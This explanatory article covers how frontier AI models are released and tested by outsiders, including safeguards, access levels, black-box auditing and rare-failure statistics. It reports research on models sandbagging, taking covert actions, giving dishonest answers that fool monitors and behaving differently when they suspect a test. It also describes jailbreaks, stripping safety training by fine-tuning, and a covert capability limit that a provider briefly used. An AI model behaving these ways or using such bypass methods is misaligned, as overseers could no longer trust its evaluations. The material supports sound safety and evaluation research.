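# Public access to frontier AI models: outside safety testing and the provider's responsibility

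## What it means to release a model and to test it from outside

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each decides largely for itself who may use its models. The company that develops a model and makes it available is its provider. A provider makes a public release when it lets anyone who signs up use the model, either through an app or through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). People outside the company can then test the model for weaknesses without being invited to.

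In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the release practices of 2018 to 2022 on a six-step scale, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models whose every component is free to download. On her account, each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false one, because there are many options between them.

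### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, adjusted through training until the model produces useful text. Members of the public rarely handle the weights and instead use a system the provider has built around the model. This system includes instructions the provider places before each conversation (the system prompt), tools such as web search, and rules about accounts, age, price and data. It often also includes classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse and stop the main model from answering when they detect it.

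A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic describes its safeguards as layers: controls on who gets access, safety training of the model, classifiers, and analysis of past traffic. Only the safety training is in the model's weights, so the provider can change the other layers without retraining the model.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's test report on the pair, describes an evaluation that put harmful requests to Fable 5 in seven languages and measured how often the response gave no help with the harm. The rate was 96.94% through the API with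 no system prompt, and 98.51% on claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Responses that gave some help with the harm were therefore about half as common on claude.ai, although the weights were the same. Anthropic adds that system prompts and classifiers differ between products and change on a different schedule from the models, so the figures hold only for early June.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that unseen content filters can distort a user's picture of how well a model performs. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks or most biology, the app passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Without that notice, a tester might credit Fable 5 with an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote. The API blocks such requests by default and returns a reason.

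The system also changes after launch. Anthropic says in a later post that it spent several weeks rewriting the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier because the first version blocked too much harmless work. At the end of June it added a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocked one reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. A researcher who ran the same test in early June and again in July would have tested two different systems under one name. Outside test results therefore mean little without the model version, the product and the date.

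### Degrees of access

Solaiman's six steps reduce, for most purposes, to four.

| Degree of access | Who can use the model | Who can test it | Whether the provider can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The provider's own staff and automated systems | Staff, and any outsiders the provider invites | Yes, and outsiders may never know |
| Restricted release | Selected organisations or vetted users | Those users and invited testers | Yes, even for a single customer |
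| Public release | Anyone who signs up and can pay | Anyone with an account, by sending inputs and reading outputs | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run the files | Anyone with the hardware, who can also inspect and alter the weights | No. The provider can publish a successor but cannot recall copies |

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any release. It can last for weeks or indefinitely, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, and Anthropic reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before launch. Scholars disagree about the definition. A common one covers systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects it and instead counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged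 tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. The common definition would exclude Mythos 5, because Anthropic and outside partners use it at the same time.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use affects everything the public later receives, because companies use their best models to build the next ones, and outsiders cannot scrutinise the choices they make in doing so. Outsiders can sometimes test the model itself at this stage, as when Anthropic gave early versions of Mythos 5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. But such testing shows what a model can do and little about how the company is using it.

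In a restricted release, the provider lets others use the model but keeps control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Toby Shevlane's "structured access", under which a developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few deployers (organisations that build the model into their own products), because the provider can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. Access restrictions can fail. Solaiman observes that users can share passwords or screens, and that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker first offered it only as a hosted service. Restrictions can also exclude people who might usefully have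 access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which drew on interviews with AI researchers, found that lack of access to the relevant models frequently limits research.

When a model is released publicly, the provider no longer selects its users, but the weights stay on servers the provider controls. The provider can still log requests, limit their rate, change the safeguards or switch the model off. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect attacks, and in June it suspended both models for every customer after a US government order. Public access can also cost money. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). An occasional user will hardly notice these prices, but they add up for a researcher running thousands of long tests.

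Open weights give testers the most access. They can study the model's internal activity, retrain it, and return years later to exactly the same version. They can also remove its safeguards, but so can anyone else, on machines the provider cannot monitor. Anyone may download the weights, but not everyone can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, and that DeepSeek v3 required about $256,000 worth. Renting computers lowers this barrier, but a closed model with a simple chat window may well reach more people than an open one that needs a rack of servers.

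### Why "is this model released?" has no single answer

The June 2026 model fits several rows of the table. Anthropic has not published its weights, so nobody outside the company can download or examine them. Most of its capabilities are nevertheless public, so the model is released for someone who wants, for example, a large program rewritten. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the older model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

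Fable 5 is not publicly available for breaking into computers unless the user defeats its safeguards. Anthropic ran the model through ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The company concluded that on cyber tasks the public gets roughly what Opus 4.8 already provided. Anthropic also planned to give selected life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. The same weights would then be public for programming but restricted for hacking and virology, with a different group of approved users for each.

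Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. When it released a newer model of similar ability for general use as Fable 5, it kept the most dangerous skills restricted. Because the model would be widely available, Anthropic's risk assessment still added two routes to harm that the company had not considered for Mythos Preview: the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions inside major governments. The company still judged the overall risk very low.

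These figures come from the provider. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), also reported that the two forms share one underlying model, but outsiders cannot confirm this directly without seeing the weights. Anthropic has since repeated the arrangement with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, relaxing the restrictions slightly so that the public form permits some searching for software vulnerabilities. In each pair, a set of safeguards separates the public release from the restricted one, so much depends on whether those safeguards work.

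### What testers attempt, and who they are

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer testing a model's safeguards looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Anthropic's *System Card* uses the term more broadly to include custom software built around the model and chains of several AI agents.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes minor ones, which reach only requests that the classifiers block out of caution, and narrow ones, which release a single harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Providers worry most about this kind because an attacker who has one need not start again for each task. The definition varies, from "most or all cyber tasks" in the *System Card* to "a wide range of harmful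 behaviors" in the later post, so the strength of a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition used. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Some external testing is done without the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming from sessions in which specialists judge how much real help a model gives in their own field. For these sessions, OpenAI may supply a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, harmful or not. A frightening result from such a model shows what it is capable of, but finding out whether a member of the public could get the same help requires testing the released system.

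An external tester is anyone outside the provider who tests a model, and how far others can rely on a tester's findings depends partly on who the tester is. Government institutes answer to a state, but the provider usually decides whether to give them access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes access as fragmented and largely ad hoc, with no shared idea of how much is enough. Institutes can still get substantial access. AISI, for example, received early versions of Mythos 5 and the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, to test as it saw fit. Anthropic's report included AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words, but *Redeploying Fable 5* gives only Anthropic's paraphrase of the verdict from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

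Contracted evaluators are firms and research groups that the provider picks and usually pays. OpenAI says that some evaluators decline payment and that payment never depends on the result. Evaluators may get access to models with fewer safeguards or to a model's written reasoning. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Evaluators under contract may still do most of their testing on a different model. Several of the firms that Anthropic engaged to attack Fable 5's defences worked mostly on Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar defences.

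Independent researchers, who include academics, security specialists and hobbyists, decide for themselves to test a model. They open an account, see what any customer sees, and choose what to publish, within the limits of the law and the provider's terms. It is not always clear who counts as independent. For example, the researchers who reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June worked at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

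Most ordinary users do not think of themselves as testers. Nobody selects or briefs them. They see the finished product in whatever setting they use it, and they share what they find by posting screenshots online. Their number and variety make up for their lack of method.

Across these groups, people with deeper access to a model tend to be less free to speak about it. An evaluator with a helpful-only model needs the company's approval to publish, while a hobbyist can post anything but sees only the model's outward behavior. Public release eases the restriction even for those with deeper access. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality when the results come from a version generally available to the public.

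Releasing a model to the public changes who can examine it and what they may say about it. It also exposes far more people to whatever earlier testers missed. This raises the questions of what public access adds to testing that invited testers could not have supplied, and what it obliges the provider to do for the model's users and for others affected by its failures.

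## What the public can and cannot test

Anyone with an ordinary account can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Security researchers call this black-box access because the tester cannot see how the model produces its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what other kinds of access add. White-box access is full access to the model. The tester can read its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input), and can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. The tester can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which is information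 about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its training data, source code and internal test results.

### Three levels of access, and the ordinary account

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a scale, meant for outside organisations that check a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Its access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model, information about it and time to work.

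| | Ordinary account | AL1 | AL2 (on top of AL1) | AL3 (on top of AL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs of the released product, with its safeguards on | Inputs and outputs before release; versions from several points in training; a helpful-only version; the full written reasoning; a switch to turn classifiers off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the system picks each next word; word probabilities; the classifiers' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective the tester defines; full access to the classifiers |
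| Information | Whatever the provider publishes | Topics included in and left out of training; the system prompt and tools; brief statements about internal test results; the safeguards and how well they perform | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; detailed methods behind internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports; the thresholds at which filters act |
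| Time | None before release; afterwards, as long as the provider serves the version | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on their reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to methods beyond that, and they admit that others may read the code differently. Companies often give less access than this. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

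An ordinary account gives less access than AL1, although both count as black-box access. Unlike a customer, an AL1 tester can switch off the classifiers and question a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues rank testing of the commercial product alone lowest in their taxonomy because it happens late, the safeguards can hide how capable the model is, and rate limits may keep the number of trials too small for a statistically significant result.

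However, the scale fits the public only roughly. An account holder can work on a model for months, longer than any invited evaluator seems to get. Some public products also give some AL2 access. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, noted that OpenAI offered a fine-tuning service to the public.

### What the account hides

Members of the public can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, only with classifiers in place, so they cannot test how either model behaves without them.

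The public also cannot see the full reasoning. Models such as these write a chain of thought, a working text, before they answer. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract it. The company wants to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. A user can ask the model why it did something, but Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them.

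The public has no access to a model's activations or to most information about its training. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. Without such information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was trained on their test questions, in which case a high score may reflect only memorization. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of company transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately reported the overlap between training and test material.

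A tester may be mistaken about which model answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when classifiers block a Fable 5 request, Opus 4.8 still answers if it is about cyberattacks, while Opus 5 now answers if it is about biology or chemistry. The app shows a notice, then keeps the conversation on the Opus model until the user switches back. A researcher who asks ten questions in one conversation and triggers a classifier on the first could get all ten answers from the wrong model. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the researcher didn't type can trigger a switch.

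Testers can avoid this problem in the app by turning off automatic switching. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows API developers how to detect a block.

For a short time, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately made its answers to requests about developing frontier language models less useful, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed the practice in its 319-page system card, where readers found it within hours of release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested and Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard,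 so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic had therefore hidden the safeguard partly because this made it harder for outsiders to test. A black-box tester who had not read the system card would probably have attributed the weaker answers to the model's limited ability.

### What a refusal can mean

Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 for a laboratory procedure that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, and the model does not provide it. The researcher wants to know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it from answering.

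If a user sees a notice that the conversation has switched to Opus 5, a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic deliberately makes these blocks broad, so a block shows only that the request resembled a risky one. The responses after the switch come from Opus 5 and are evidence about that model.

If Fable 5 itself declines, its safety training is the likely cause. But a model may decline in the same words whether or not it could have done the task. A vague or faulty answer is even harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, it may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), or a hidden safeguard of the kind Anthropic used in June may be responsible. A confident, detailed answer does not prove ability either. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that frontier models can give strategically dishonest answers to harmful requests,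 and that these answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor they tested.

Someone testing a model through an ordinary account may be unable to tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or has that knowledge but is blocked by a safeguard from sharing it. The difference matters a great deal for risk, because one good jailbreak or a theft of the weights would remove the safeguard and give an attacker access to what the model knows. If the model lacks the knowledge, a jailbreak gains the attacker nothing.

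AL1 would bring the researcher close to an answer. With the classifiers off, the researcher could see whether the model still declines. If it does, the researcher could test the helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse. The full chain of thought may also show whether the model was withholding something or did not know what to do. If the helpful-only version also fails, fine-tuning at AL2 can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompting misses, and activations at AL3 can help detect sandbagging. If the model fails repeatedly under all these conditions, it probably lacks the ability, though a better way to draw out the skill might still be found. An approved user of Mythos 5 can make part of the comparison, because that model runs on the same weights with fewer safeguards.

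### Cost, limits and repeatability

Even questions that suit black-box testing need many trials, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The Future of Life Institute listed programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that gave safety researchers about $1,000 of free API credit but still applied the standard usage policies. At Fable 5's launch price, $1,000 buys at most 20 million output tokens. Running a thousand prompts ten times each, with answers of 4,000 tokens, would use 40 million. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Researchers testing how reliably the biology classifier blocks dangerous requests therefore pay even for the requests it blocks.

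Repeating someone else's test is harder than paying for one's own. Anthropic's update to its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 reached its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until then, a test's result could depend on where the customer had bought access. Anthropic also says it is adjusting the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to account for "a range of account trust signals", so two researchers could send the same prompt on the same day and get different treatment.

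Those changes were at least announced. According to Goldman, developers complained earlier in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, performed worse because of changes the company had quietly made.

If a second tester cannot reproduce a reported jailbreak, the first report may have been wrong, or the provider may have fixed the problem since. Nobody outside the company can tell which without access to the old version. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it. Ordinary customers have no guarantee of this access, and once the provider retires a version, nobody outside can repeat the test.

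Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should expect authors who make safety claims to publish their prompts, code, scoring rules and exact version identifiers, unless doing so would be dangerous. These records let others see what the tester did and judge whether it was sound, but they do not restore access to a system that is no longer available.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

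Casper and colleagues begin their argument with the number of possible inputs, which is far too large for anyone to cover. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They can prove that a failure exists by finding one query that produces a harmful answer, but without further assumptions they cannot prove that no failures remain, however many harmless answers they get.

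White-box methods can search for failures more efficiently. A tester can use gradients to see which changes to an input would bring the model closer to misbehaving, whereas a black-box tester must try one change after another. White-box methods also find attacks that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of. Access to the model's internals may also provide a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester who suspects that a model tailors its answers to users' politics can only compare many answers. A tester with access to the activations can check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative from liberal users. If it does not, there is better reason to believe that the model will treat them alike.

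Black-box testers also struggle to find the cause of a failure. They cannot study a filter apart from the model behind it, so they may not know which part failed. The provider may then train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying fault.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a newer problem, strengthens the argument. It is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the test and then misbehave in use. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, starts from this problem in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026).

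Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test, which Apollo Research calls verbalized evaluation awareness. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to its task. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that reasoning about being tested changed o3's behaviour. Nobody could run this experiment from an ordinary account, because it doesn't let users edit the model's reasoning.

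A model may also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activations and found signs of this unverbalized awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6, some forms of bad behaviour increased. Anthropic's June 2026 test report on Claude Sonnet 5 records significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models.

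Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's full chain of thought, its activations and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune it. If a company can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tool. It also argues that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness distorts every black-box result. The published figures do not establish this last claim, because they cover only a few models and particular kinds of misconduct. Apollo carries out this type of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the access it recommends. Still, the figures show that good behaviour in a black-box test is weaker evidence than it appears.

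If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, this should distort misuse tests less than tests of the model's own honesty. An attacker can send exactly the text that a researcher sent. If that text gets the researcher dangerous help, it will probably get the attacker the same help, even if the model treated it as a test.

### What black-box testers can conclude

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data or code can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or code cannot tell how the finished model will act. Querying the finished model shows this directly. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing the car and inspecting its parts.

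The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that many audits will need more access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Which view a tester should follow depends largely on the claim being tested. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* likewise found that the access researchers need varies greatly with their subject.

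A tester who obtains dangerous help from a public model even once can refute any claim that its safeguards always work, without knowing which part failed. Testers can also estimate failure rates if they define the kind of request in advance. Suppose 3,000 requests drawn at random from a set of ordinary medical questions produce no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate for such questions is below 0.1%. This figure gives no assurance about what a deliberate search would find, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

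A model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently than it would in practice. Cen and Alur's further claim that black-box results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice is therefore too strong, at least for behaviour that this suspicion may affect.

Anyone with an account can test the system that people really use, with its filters, prompts and fallbacks in place. This is an advantage over the deeper access that companies grant by invitation, because even when an invited evaluator tests the ordinary version, the provider may change it before launch. The provider does not choose the public testers or approve their methods, although its terms of service may limit what they can try. It also usually does not know their questions in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to those cases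 without fixing the flaw.

An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a product gave dangerous advice on a given date, how often it did so, or that it treated two groups of users differently. They cannot show that the model lacks an ability, that no jailbreak exists, or why a failure happened. A provider that wants such claims to be credible has to give someone more access.

### Open weights

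Open weights remove most of these obstacles. No provider can switch the tester to a different model or retire the version during a study. A second laboratory can download the same files and repeat the work exactly. Anyone with enough hardware gets most of the model access in AL3, but not all the information, because a company may publish the weights and still withhold its training data and internal test reports.

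The earlier question about the refusal is also easier to answer with an open model, because a researcher can fine-tune it until it stops refusing and see what it knows. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. Malicious users can do the same, so an open model's refusal rate gives little idea of how dangerous it is. Testers need to measure what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

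Open models also help people test closed ones. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed model. Much of the evidence that white-box testing works also comes from open models. In mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had not. Findings from inside an open model may not hold for the closed models of those last three companies, so researchers still have to confirm them by querying the closed models.

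Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so anyone who prefers a flawed version can keep it after the provider corrects the flaw. Testing after release can still warn users and improve the next model, but any danger that would justify withholding the weights has to be found before the provider publishes them.

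## Why wide use shows failures that earlier testing misses, and whether that is a reason to release

A provider may test a model in thousands of conversations before release, and the public may then hold a hundred million conversations with it in a single day. Some failures are so rare that the tests will almost certainly miss them, yet users will encounter them within hours. OpenAI has long argued that this is a reason to release models step by step and learn from their use.

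### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that n test conversations include at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Testers who have seen no failures can use the same formula to estimate how high the failure rate could still be, as in the earlier example of 3,000 medical questions. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day, though the true number might be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million conversations without a failure, which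 is as many as the public has in three days.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give a smaller example in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days bring two or three and others none. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a larger hypothetical case, with more than a billion people running AI agents continuously. Even a one-in-a-billion failure would then happen many times.

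### From a failure to a report

A failure becomes known only if someone notices it and reports it. If one in ten affected users notices a failure, and one in ten of those users reports it, 1% of failures lead to a report.

| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show it | Failures in 100 million daily conversations | Reports, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 a day | 100 a day |
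| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 a day | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 a day | 1 in ten days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 1 in ten days | 1 in about three years |

If a failure occurs once in ten million uses, the tests had a 0.1% chance of finding it, while public use will probably reveal it within weeks. But about a hundred people will have encountered it by the time the first report arrives. If a failure occurs once in a billion uses, even public use is unlikely to reveal it, unless it is so destructive that nobody could overlook it.

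The 1% is only an assumption, and the real share must vary greatly with the kind of failure. People notice when a chatbot insults them but may miss a slightly wrong drug dose, and someone who wanted help with a crime has no reason to report getting it. Automated monitoring can raise the share substantially, though mainly for failures the provider already knows to look for.

### Where the calculation breaks down

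The calculation treats every conversation, in testing and in public use, as a random draw from the same pool. But attackers search for a request that works, and Angell and colleagues found that ordinary differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated that chance for each version. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, the estimate rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the most successful rephrasing. An attacker who finds that rephrasing would therefore get harmful answers more often than the average rate suggests.

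Attackers can also get harmful help by repeating a request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it did so at least once on 74.0%. An AI judge scored the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the 74%.

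Ordinary users also differ from testers, and may have kinds of conversations that no tester thought to write. Passing 10,000 other tests provides no evidence about those conversations, and running more tests of the same sort wouldn't help. How people use a model also changes over time. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

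Slow harms do not fit the formula. A reply that agrees a little too readily with a troubled user may look harmless, but months of such replies may harm them. No single conversation counts as a failure, so adding users does not help detect the harm unless someone follows the same people over time.

### Forecasting failures from a smaller sample

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful misses the small chance that a refused request could have produced a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each request and call it the elicitation probability. If request i has elicitation probability p_i, and each request gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). When every p_i is the same, this reduces to the earlier formula. In practice a few requests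 tend to account for most of the risk, so forecasting failures requires predicting the highest elicitation probabilities among far more requests than anyone has tested.

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other rare maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly at high enough scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution whose tail has that shape.

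Suppose the top 1% of requests succeed at least once in 10^8 attempts, and the top 0.1% at least once in 10^6. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes it will fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 4.5 for the top 0.01% and about 3.4 for the top 0.001%. A provider that had tested 1,000 requests and seen no successes in 100,000 tries each would then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to succeed about once in 2,400 tries.

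The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and in the misuse tests 86% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, forecasts of the single worst request came that close 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

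A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the estimate is still useful when there is no other. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful text, because this takes little computation, and the researchers ran only smaller tests on harmful answers in general. They never forecast further than three orders of magnitude. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of request as the testers and that attackers would not adapt to the model, so the method accounts for a larger number of requests but not for new kinds.

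Estimating each elicitation probability can take thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, sample from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The results agreed with brute-force estimates but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction on another small open model, which they blended with a less safe variant.

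The correction goes wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that if the original model might produce a failure that the unsafe version almost never does, that failure gets an enormous weight when it does appear, and the estimate becomes erratic. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, judging by the model's activations. Angell's method needs the model's weights and Liu's needs its activations, so an outsider with an ordinary account cannot apply either to a closed model.

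### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's researchers have tried to solve the other half of the problem, the difference between testers and users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts.

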